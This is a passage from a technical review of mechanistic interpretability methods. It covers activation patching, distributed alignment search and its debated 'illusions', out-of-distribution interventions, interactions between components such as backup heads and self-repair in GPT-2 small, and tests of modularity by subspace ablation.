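They found a case of this in the feed-forward block of GPT-2 small's layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name-movers. Earlier work had found that this block contributes little to the Mary task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn the direction whose patch best produces a desired answer. The patches were meant to transfer the order of the names. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed and how often it changed the model's answer.

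| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden activation of the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching a whole feed-forward block slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when they deleted the disconnected part of the direction, meaning the part that cannot affect the block's output. Much of a feed-forward block's hidden space is disconnected in this way. The output matrix maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions cannot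 affect anything downstream. Makelov and colleagues argue that directions like the one they patched probably exist in every feed-forward block between two components that communicate.

The problem may also affect attempts to edit facts in a model. A patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple change to the weights, so an edit can change a fact by activating a dormant direction in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain why edits to such layers often work.

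### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their main argument is that the test for illusions also rules out good explanations. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third value carries the signal, and patching it from x = 5 into x = 1 correctly changes the output to 5. But when they keep only the part of this direction that affects the output, the patch gives 1.8, so the direction would count as illusory under the test.

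This calculation is less damaging than it seems, because it depends on leaving that part at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching the whole subspace that the part spans, which means rescaling the part to length 1. In the toy network, the result is then 5 again, the same as for the direction they regard as illusory, so the rescaled test can't distinguish the two directions there.

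Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2. They think a direction that changes only 4.2% of the answers, in a model that does the task correctly over 90% of the time, looks like a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that 46.7% of the logit difference is a lot for one component, since three such components together would reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the experiments on facts was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only have learned to return one answer.

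They also disagree about what the geometry means. Activations naturally vary along directions that the next matrix ignores, so Wu and colleagues see no reason to distrust a direction just because it includes some of this variation. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the toy network's hidden layer would make the illusory direction look like the real one, but reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components. They also concede that the block could contain two real signals that normally cancel, but find it implausible that this would happen in block after block.

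### When a part does more than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare every learned patch with a patch of the whole activation, which requires no training. They prove that, to a first-order (linear) approximation, the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts one at a time sum to the effect of patching the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction.

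In the two-coordinate example, patching along the diagonal changes the output by 1. Patching along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, moves the state to (0, −1) and changes the output by −1. Patching the whole activation moves the state to (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0.

Their experiments suggest that training often selects such directions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, they patched the last vector before the output on a film-review sentiment task. Patching the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the review. Patching only one direction learned by DAS had three times that effect, and across six small models the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The usual training objective rewards a larger effect without limit. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to target the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared.

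This comparison changes how we should read both sides of the earlier dispute. The learned direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block fails it badly, because patching the direction has an effect of 46.7%, against −8% for patching the whole block. But the learned direction in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider a success, also has a larger effect than the whole stream, at 140.7% against 123.6%. Patching the whole residual stream changes more than half of the answers, so the stream carries the position of the names, but the extra effect of the learned direction is not further evidence for this.

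### Do patched activations leave the normal range?

Many interventions produce states that never occur in normal use, like (0, 1) in the two-coordinate example. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching individual coordinates will eventually produce abnormal states for almost any shape of data. If normal activations fill a disc of radius 1, for example, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinates avoids this.

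Tests on Llama-based models with 7 or 8 billion parameters covered three common methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, rebuilding activations from learned features, and a version of DAS. All three moved activations further from their natural distribution than sets of natural activations are from one another.

An abnormal state can be harmless if later components ignore the abnormal part, but it is misleading if it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which adding an average difference changed the answer from B to A, as intended. In one of the two cases, the answer changed only because the addition switched on a unit that is off for every natural A. They do not settle how to tell harmless cases from misleading ones in general.

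One way to check a patch is to measure how far the patched activation lies from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (which score a language model's answers), flags a patch if this distance exceeds a threshold. It classes a flagged patch as harmful if the patch also has a large effect, but patching a genuine link would have a large effect too.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested measures of a patch's distance from normal activations by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed later activity out of its normal pattern. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to find which successful interventions depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures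 scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying these interventions, where 0.5 is chance. Patches that depended on the hidden pathways tended to be closer to normal activations than the other successful patches.

Liu and Chen got better results by looking downstream. They repeated each intervention while keeping every later feed-forward neuron at the final position within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer. The answer's margin shrank if the answer had depended on neurons being outside that range. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

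DAS was especially prone to using the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on those pathways. This fits Tanyel and Ayvaz's finding that the objective rewards whatever produces a larger effect.

In unmodified models, the same test showed that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including whole-activation patches and ordinary DAS, relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. This suggests that such errors are rare, but the test detected no more than 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of neuron values was abnormal, so it would miss most natural cases of that kind too.

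Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. DAS still sometimes changed whether the model chose a singular or plural verb, even when Liu and Chen prevented it from using the direction it would normally find and the activation's main directions of variation. With one main direction excluded, 49 of its 154 successes relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen call these 49 successes candidates because, in a model without planted pathways, they had no independent way to check which mechanism produced the answer.

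## Do the effects of separate components add up?

Suppose patching one attention head lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 1, and patching another head in the same layer lowers it by 2. If everything after that layer were linear, patching both heads would lower it by exactly 3. Any other result means something downstream combined their outputs nonlinearly. We can therefore measure computation directly, without fitting a map, by how much the effect of patching both heads differs from the sum of their separate effects.

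Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the same idea to one component and the rest of the model. Later layers receive the component's output added to a bypass, which is everything else in the stream at that point. Each of the two can have its clean value (1) or its corrupted value (0), so there are four possible runs. Let $Y_{01}$ be the output when the component is corrupted and the bypass is clean, and so on. Then

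$$\underbrace{Y_{11} - Y_{01}}_{\text{noising effect}} = \underbrace{Y_{10} - Y_{00}}_{\text{denoising effect}} + \underbrace{Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}}_{\text{interaction}}$$

In causal inference, the noising effect is called the natural indirect effect, and the denoising effect is called the pure indirect effect. The denoising effect is "pure" because only the component changes while the bypass keeps its corrupted value. The interaction is how much the component's effect grows when the bypass goes from corrupted to clean. The noising effect includes this interaction, though researchers have often read the noising effect as the component's own contribution.

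The interaction is zero for any linear function, so a nonzero interaction proves that something downstream is nonlinear. A zero interaction doesn't prove linearity, because effects can add up without being linear, as in a² + b².

### AND and OR gates

Let a be the component's value and b the bypass's value, both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Output | $Y_{11}$ | $Y_{01}$ | $Y_{10}$ | $Y_{00}$ | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
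|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a AND b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| a OR b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In an AND gate with inputs a and b, corrupting a breaks the output, but restoring a has no effect while b is still corrupted. In an OR gate, corrupting a has no effect because b is enough, and restoring a alone repairs the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses these gates to explain why noising (corrupting) and denoising (restoring) can find different components. Its example is a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. Noising finds both the head and the neuron, while denoising finds only the neuron.

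*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in circuits built from AND, OR and addition, noising can't recover a complete OR gate and denoising can't recover a complete AND gate. Most automatic methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss components that have a substitute.

Whether effects add up also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose two components each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at 0, so their interaction is zero in logits. With only two possible answers, the probability of the correct one rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with one component and 0.98 with both. The interaction in probabilities is −0.28, so the two independent contributions look like an OR gate.

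### Similar prompts hide interactions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can't exceed the product of how far the component's output moves between the two inputs, how far the bypass moves, and the greatest curvature of the downstream computation in the region between the four runs. Curvature is how fast the slope changes, so a linear function has none.

For example, suppose later layers square the total they receive, and the component moves from 0 to 2 while the bypass moves from 0 to 3. The interaction is 25 − 4 − 9 + 0 = 12, which is 2 × 3 times the curvature of x², which is 2. If both moves were half as large, the interaction would fall to 3, a quarter of its size, whereas a linear effect would halve. Interactions therefore shrink faster than linear effects as the two prompts become more alike, so researchers may find no interaction simply because their prompts were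 very similar.

This may explain why a 2020 study of gender bias by Vig and colleagues found that noising and denoising gave nearly equal effects. Its prompts differed by one word, such as "she" and "he". Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every head in GPT-2 small by each method on several tasks:

| Task | What the corruption changes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word, from singular to plural or back | 0.996 |
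| Mary task | swaps the two names | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | one gendered word | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | the last two digits of a year | 0.513 |
| Mary task | uses three new names | 0.509 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32. The correlation was even lower in some larger models, such as 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

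The number of changed words is a poor measure of how similar two prompts are for the model. The Greater-Than corruption changes only two digits, yet the two rankings agree about as poorly as they do when every name changes. A researcher therefore has to measure the interaction to know whether it is small. Rank correlation gives every head the same weight, including the many with almost no effect, so a low value can exaggerate the disagreement about heads with larger effects.

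Interactions are rare in transformers compiled by Tracr, which are a popular kind of benchmark. Tracr turns short programs into transformer weights, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, the interaction was negligible for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own subspace, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so two changes rarely enter the same nonlinear step. A method for finding circuits could do well on these programs and still fail on a trained model.

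### Does removing the interaction help?

Ranking components by the denoising effect alone might be better, since noising mixes two quantities. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this on the Mary task with 1,000 pairs of sentences, using three new names in each corrupted sentence. The table shows effects on the logit difference, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
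|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) | +0.54 |
| 4.11 | previous-token | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 (7) | +0.45 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.20 (8) | 0.99 (3) | +0.79 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | +1.24 |
| 9.9 | name-mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | name-mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |

Noising ranks name-mover head 9.6 among the three most harmful heads. Denoising ranks it second in importance, but puts head 8.6, the most important head by noising, near the bottom. Noising also places all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while denoising places only one there. Removing the interaction therefore corrects some ranking errors but introduces others.

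The choice of corrupted sentence probably explains much of this pattern. This sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Head 3.0's clean output can still indicate the position of a repeated name, but a name-mover that uses this signal has neither name to copy. The signal changes the measured output only if the right names are also present, so the signal and the names combine as a logical AND. By contrast, a name-mover's clean output already contains "Mary", so it raises the logit of "Mary" in any sentence.

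Using more similar prompts would shrink the interactions, but it would also hide part of the mechanism. When the corruption only swaps the names, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. When the corruption uses three new names instead, one of these heads, 5.5, ranks second.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. That seems right, although the interaction's sign doesn't identify a mechanism. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, called negative name-movers, lower the logits of the names they attend to and so work against the correct answer. Both have positive interactions, as head 3.0 does, but for a different reason. The S-inhibition heads make the negative name-movers more harmful.

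### Groups of components

An explanation of a behaviour usually names a set of components, so researchers also need to know what happens when they patch several at once. For components A and B,

$$\text{effect of both} = \text{effect of A} + \text{effect of B} + \text{group interaction}$$

With more components, every pair, every set of three, and so on adds a further term. Corrupting either input of an AND gate lowers the output by 1, and corrupting both also lowers it by 1, so the group interaction is 1 − 2 = −1. For an OR gate, corrupting either input alone has no effect and corrupting both lowers the output by 1, so the group interaction is 1 − 0 = +1. These signs are the reverse of those for a single component because the group interaction measures how A's effect changes when B goes from clean to corrupted, rather than from corrupted to clean.

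In the Greater-Than task, for example, ablating GPT-2 small's feed-forward block 1 lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating block 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops. Each block partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time underestimates their combined effect.

Group interactions are weaker evidence of nonlinearity than single-component interactions, because one component may feed the other. Suppose A writes x and B passes it to the output unchanged. Removing A, B or both lowers the output by x. The group interaction is therefore −x, as large as for an AND gate, though both steps are linear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative group interactions for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. We would expect that from a chain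 of heads even if every link were linear. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports sizeable interactions between components in different layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which could also arise from linear links.

Additive predictions can still be useful. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) fitted a model in which each head has its own fixed effect on the Mary task, then predicted the results of ablating new sets of heads with an R² of about 0.76. Some of the error was systematic. Ablating the main name-movers and the negative name-movers together gave a result 1.83 logits away from the sum of their separate effects.

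### Faithful circuits that are incomplete

Researchers usually test a circuit for faithfulness, which is how well the model performs when they ablate everything outside the circuit. This ablates many components at once, so the result includes all the interactions among them. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified for the Mary task keep 87% of the model's logit difference in this test.

But a faithful circuit can leave out half of the mechanism. For example, Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical sub-circuits joined by an OR. Either sub-circuit alone is faithful, but the model uses both. They therefore added a second test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike after the same heads are knocked out of both. Their circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found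 sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, 87% of the original logit difference.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the circuit alone had the larger effect in 860 of the 1,000 pairs of sentences. The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the difference. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been ablated. No single number describes these heads' contribution, because they help the model give the right name when the circuit works and push it toward the wrong one when it doesn't.

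### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues first noticed such interactions when they knocked out all three name-movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to write the correct name. They called the eight with the largest direct effects "backup name-movers". They suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

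Dropout turned out not to be necessary. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model whose training didn't use it. They ablated one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally push down the leading token, pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. (Dropout may still have encouraged backups in GPT-2.)

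In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and the model sometimes did better without the head.

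Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Suppose a head contributes 1 to a logit that totals 10, and removing the head makes the stream vector 5% shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, so the remaining 9 becomes 9.47, and the logit falls by 0.53 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as only a rough indication. They traced some of the rest to small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less when it is removed.

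The negative name-movers behave similarly. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the Mary task to them, because they suppress "Mary" less when the name-movers no longer promote it. In GPT-2 XL, other components account for more of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that the model recovered 0.97 logits after ten heads were ablated, of which 0.51 came from components other than the suppressing heads and normalisation. Repair also appeared in a smaller model when the researchers only stored the heads' weights at low precision, so it doesn't require deleting anything.

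### What the interaction term explains

The decomposition explains why noising underrates the name-movers and several of their backups. In the clean run, the rest of the model makes up for the loss of head 9.9, so noising it has a small effect. Inserting its clean output into the corrupted run has a large effect. Suppression probably contributes to this difference, since a negative name-mover can't attend to "Mary" in a sentence that doesn't contain the name. Noising also underrates the four of the eight backups that behave much like name-movers, ranking them between 15th and 128th, while denoising ranks them between 4th and 12th.

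A negative interaction doesn't show which head backs up which. Three of those four heads have almost the same effect whether or not the name-movers are working. But the effect of head 10.2, whose own interaction is close to zero, grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name-movers are removed. Finding such relationships still requires ablating groups.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, do this search without testing every combination. They ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name-movers, and rank heads by how much their effect grows. This growth equals the sum of all the group interactions between that head and the name-movers. They also prove that some backups can't be detected in the intact model, because an inactive backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect there as an irrelevant head.

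Their ranking placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that three backups barely respond. If those three ranked at random and the other five ranked perfectly, the score would be about 81%. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that Gong and colleagues set heads to zero and measured the change in the whole output distribution, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched in values from another sentence and measured only the logit difference.

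### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many "backup" components are counterweights, which oppose a signal all the time and oppose it less when it weakens. A backup in the usual sense would wait for a failure. An ablation tests only one strength of the signal, so it can't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore tested a range of strengths in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged whether statements were true. One or two neurons carried about half of the verdict, and the researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to the value for the opposite answer.

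The contributions of most later components changed roughly in a straight line with intervention strength, rather than staying flat and then rising, as they should if a component switches on. Of 81 directions that the main neurons could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three strengths predicted the results at two others with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. On the Mary task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights.

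If this is right, some self-repair is linear transfer with a negative sign. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the head added. Removing the head changes the logit by only 0.3x, which looks like self-repair. But the head's effect is 0.3x whether the rest of the model is clean or corrupted, so the interaction is zero.

A linear counterweight can't explain the behavior of head 9.9, whose effect changes from 2.58 to 0.29 depending on the state of the rest of the model. The two findings are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of one signal within its normal range, while the interaction for head 9.9 compares sentences with entirely different names. A component's response can be nearly linear within one context and have a different slope in another.

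## When should components count as distinct units?

The size of an interaction depends on what an analyst treats as one component. If head 9.9 and its backups counted as one unit, their interaction would be internal to that unit, and the unit's effect would probably look steadier than any one head's. Whether a link looks linear also depends on this choice, so analysts need a reason for dividing a network one way rather than another.

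Researchers use at least five criteria, and each can miss something.

| Criterion | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate place in the architecture | whether the designers built the parts as separate heads, blocks or layers | functions that spread over several heads, and heads with several functions |
| Dense links inside, sparse links outside | how strongly the weights connect parts within a group and between groups | weak links with large effects, and different functions that share links |
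| Selective response | whether a part is active for one function and not for another | activity that nothing downstream uses |
| Selective damage | whether removing a part impairs one function and spares another | functions that share machinery, and parts with backups |
| Simple description of the links | how much an analyst must specify to predict what one part does to another | complexity that has moved inside the parts |

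Architecture is the easiest criterion to apply. Every attention head has its own weights and adds its own output to the residual stream, so an analyst can remove one head without touching the others. But the designers fixed those boundaries before training, and training can spread one function across several heads or give one head several functions.

### Dense links inside, sparse links outside

Herbert Simon gave the classic account of this criterion in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. His example is a well-insulated building whose rooms have thick walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. Temperatures even out between the cubicles in a room long before they even out between rooms. An analyst can therefore study each room on its own over a short period, though over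 a longer one each room depends on the average temperatures of the others.

Unlike the building, a transformer has nothing that slowly approaches equilibrium, and its later components can amplify a weak signal. For example, if a head's query-side reading is 30, a contribution of 0.1 to the key-side reading adds 3 to the attention score. If two tokens start with equal scores, adding 3 to one of them raises its attention weight from 50% to 95%. A group of heads can therefore depend heavily on weak links to the rest of the model.

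Wang applied the same criterion to a transformer, using GPT-2 small's weights to find communities of densely linked heads. One community contained both induction heads and name-movers, so dense links don't guarantee a single function. Both kinds of head copy tokens, which may be why they share channels. Wang also mentions work that groups heads that are active together, but these heads aren't necessarily connected, since two heads can be active together just because both read the same signal.

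### Selective response and selective damage

Neuroscientists often look for neurons that respond to one function and not another, because this is easier than damaging neurons and measuring what goes wrong. But these responses can be misleading, as Saha and colleagues found in small recurrent networks, which update the same set of units at every time step. The networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour together, and a cue indicated which one to report.

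Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction of activity that best predicted each quantity. The R² was 0.77 for motion, 0.76 for colour and above 0.999 for the cue. But deleting any of these directions at every time step changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks could do the task without them, presumably because other directions carried the same information.

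Damaging a part gives better evidence that a function depends on it, but damaging one part is not enough to show that the part is specific to that function. Suppose two tasks share one mechanism, and the harder task needs 90% of it while the easier one needs 50%. Removing 30% of the mechanism breaks the harder task and spares the easier one, even though nothing in the network is specific to either. No amount of removal would break the easier task and spare the harder one. This is why researchers look for a double dissociation, in which damage to A impairs function 1 and spares function 2, while damage to B does the reverse.

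### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues argue that networks can fail this test neuron by neuron and still pass it for subspaces. They define three levels of modularity by the kind of matrix Q that an analyst needs to separate two functions:

- At the unit level, each function has its own neurons, so Q only has to reorder them.
- At the orthogonal level, each function has its own subspace at right angles to the other's, and Q is a rotation.
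- At the linear level, the subspaces can meet at other angles, and Q is any invertible matrix that doesn't stretch some directions too much more than others.

For example, if one neuron holds t + p and another holds t − p, a rotation separates t from p. If one holds t + p and the other holds p, no rotation can separate them, but an invertible matrix can, by subtracting the second neuron from the first to get t and leaving the second as p.

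The levels are nested, so a network that is modular at the unit level is also modular at the other two. For each pair of tasks, the test has four steps:

1. Record the network's activity h on both tasks.
2. Train Q together with two linear readouts, so that one block of entries in Qh is enough to produce the answers to task 1 and another block is enough for task 2. The remaining entries form a residual subspace.
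3. Run the network on new trials. At every time step, multiply h by Q, set one task's block to zero, multiply by the inverse of Q, and let the network continue.
4. Measure the accuracy on both tasks.

The training in the second step rewards a block for containing enough information, while the last two steps measure whether the network depends on that block. The test isn't circular because a block can contain the information without the network depending on it, as happened with the regression directions.

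The score is the double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\left(\min(s_1, s_2) - \max(c_1, c_2),\; 0\right)$$

Here $s_1$ is the drop in accuracy on task 1 when its own subspace is missing, and $c_1$ is the drop when task 2's subspace is missing. The terms $s_2$ and $c_2$ are defined the same way for task 2.

In the motion and colour networks, accuracy was 87.2% on both tasks before any ablation. Removing the motion subspace lowered motion accuracy to 50.8% and colour accuracy to 83.6%. Removing the colour subspace lowered colour accuracy to 55.8% and motion accuracy to 84.6%. The smaller selective fall is 31.4 points and the larger collateral fall is 3.6 points, so the index is about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% on these tasks, so even complete loss of each ability with no collateral damage would give an index of only about 0.37. The linear level was necessary for these networks, because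 reordering or rotating their units gave scores near zero for every subspace size.

### The scores for networks with 11 tasks

In their main experiment, Saha and colleagues trained 256-unit recurrent networks on 11 tasks each. They compared two tasks that share no computation. In one, the network responds in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and in the other it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of relu, as their activation function. Others used tanh, which is S-shaped and flattens at −1 and 1.

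| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, 74% of the units varied mainly with one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh network. Earlier researchers had concluded from such figures that tanh networks are not modular. Removing the most specialised tanh units harmed the other task at least as much as the intended one, which gave a score of 0.00, and a learned assignment of units raised the score to only 0.08. The subspaces, however, showed a clear double dissociation, so the earlier conclusion holds for single units but not for the network as a whole.

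The exact values may not be reliable. Every rotation is also an invertible matrix, so the best linear score can't be lower than the best orthogonal one. Yet the softplus network's score fell from 0.73 to 0.70, so either the search missed the best matrix or the scores are noisy. The linear scores are also the highest that Saha and colleagues obtained over several subspace sizes and stretching limits, and they come from only one pair of unrelated tasks.

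The controls are more convincing. In the motion and colour networks, the real matrices scored 0.26, while random matrices with the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009 and matrices trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. A linear map's flexibility alone therefore can't create a double dissociation.

Pairs of tasks that shared their main computation never dissociated. In one pair, the network chose the stronger of two stimuli, with or without a delay between them. In another, a cue told the network which stimuli to compare. The highest score for either pair was 0.05, even with the best settings. This is reassuring about the method, but it also shows a limit of double dissociation. A network could have a distinct memory component that only the delayed task uses. Removing it would impair that task and spare the other, but anything that broke the comparison would impair both, so the reverse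 pattern would never appear.

The residual subspace may contain shared machinery of this kind. In the motion and colour networks, removing it lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points.

### Double dissociation and linear transfer

In "linear modularity," "linear" describes the matrix an analyst uses to find the subspaces. The subspaces may interact nonlinearly, even when the analyst finds a perfect double dissociation.

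Suppose two units hold tanh(a + b) and tanh(a − b). Task 1 uses a, task 2 uses b, and the network does one task at a time, with the other task's quantity set to zero. Half the sum of the units then carries a signal only during task 1, and half their difference carries a signal only during task 2. Removing either direction destroys the task that uses it and leaves the other untouched. But a and b interfere when both are nonzero. When a is 1, half the sum is 0.76 if b is 0 and 0.48 if b is 1.

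The networks with 11 tasks also did one task per trial, so their scores can't show this kind of interference. The motion and colour networks are a better test because both signals were present together, although accuracy is too coarse a measure to detect a small interaction.

### Retrieval in vision and language models

Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style in vision models, and syntax and meaning in language models, dissociate "under subspace ablation". However, their experiments on those models tested the subspaces by retrieval and did not ablate them. In their discussion, they propose measuring the effect of removing the subspaces as a next step.

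For the vision models, they rendered 800 photographs in 800 artistic styles and trained Q to put pictures of the same scene close together in one subspace and pictures in the same style close together in the other. They then tested Q on combinations of 100 new scenes and 100 new styles, finding each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, they compared how often the neighbours shared the picture's style in the style subspace and in the content subspace. A ratio of 1 between these two rates means no separation.

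| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other vision models gave similar results, but ResNets, an older convolutional design, showed almost no separation of style. Some of the invertible maps stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another, so they may have relied on directions in which the model's activity barely varies.

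The language results follow the same pattern. In Pythia-410M, the syntax subspace of the invertible map was about 16 times as accurate as the meaning subspace at finding a sentence with the same grammatical template. The meaning subspace was about three times as accurate as the syntax subspace at finding a paraphrase. Reordering the units gave ratios of only 1.5 and 1.2. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that shared words make paraphrases easier to find, but this doesn't explain the syntax result, since sentences with the same template had few words in common.

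These results are good evidence that a linear map can separate the two kinds of information on new examples. The same training on Swin-Base with shuffled labels produced almost no separation. But retrieval measures how the subspaces respond, and the motion and colour networks kept working without the directions that best predicted what they had to report. Retrieval therefore doesn't show that removing the syntax subspace would impair grammar but not meaning.

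### Moving the boundary past a relu

Suppose a and b are bits, a neuron computes relu(a + b − 1), and a later component reads the neuron's output with a fixed weight. The neuron outputs 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it computes AND.

| Where the source ends | What the source contains | What the link does | Linear R² of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the relu | the two bits | computes AND | 2/3 |
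| After the relu | the two bits and the neuron | copies the result | 1 |

Both rows describe the same network, and where the boundary is drawn only determines whether the conjunction counts as part of the link or part of the source.

In a standard transformer, an analyst can make every link linear by ending each unit just after a nonlinear step and treating normalisation as part of the unit that reads the stream. Whole heads, whole feed-forward blocks and single neurons all meet these conditions. The links between such units are therefore linear regardless of what the model learned. A simple description of the links is useful only if the units are also simple enough to describe.

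### Units made from the weights

Researchers can learn the units from the weights instead of accepting the architecture's boundaries. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) do this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, using their method, adversarial parameter decomposition.

The method splits each weight matrix W into subcomponents:

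$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction $v_c$ and writes one direction $u_c$. This resembles the singular value decomposition that Merullo and colleagues applied to attention heads, but the directions need not be perpendicular and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. Their effect on the model's output also determines which directions the method chooses. It works roughly as follows:

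1. Start with many subcomponents for each matrix, plus a remainder that makes their sum exactly equal to the original weights.
2. Train a second network to estimate how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs all of it).
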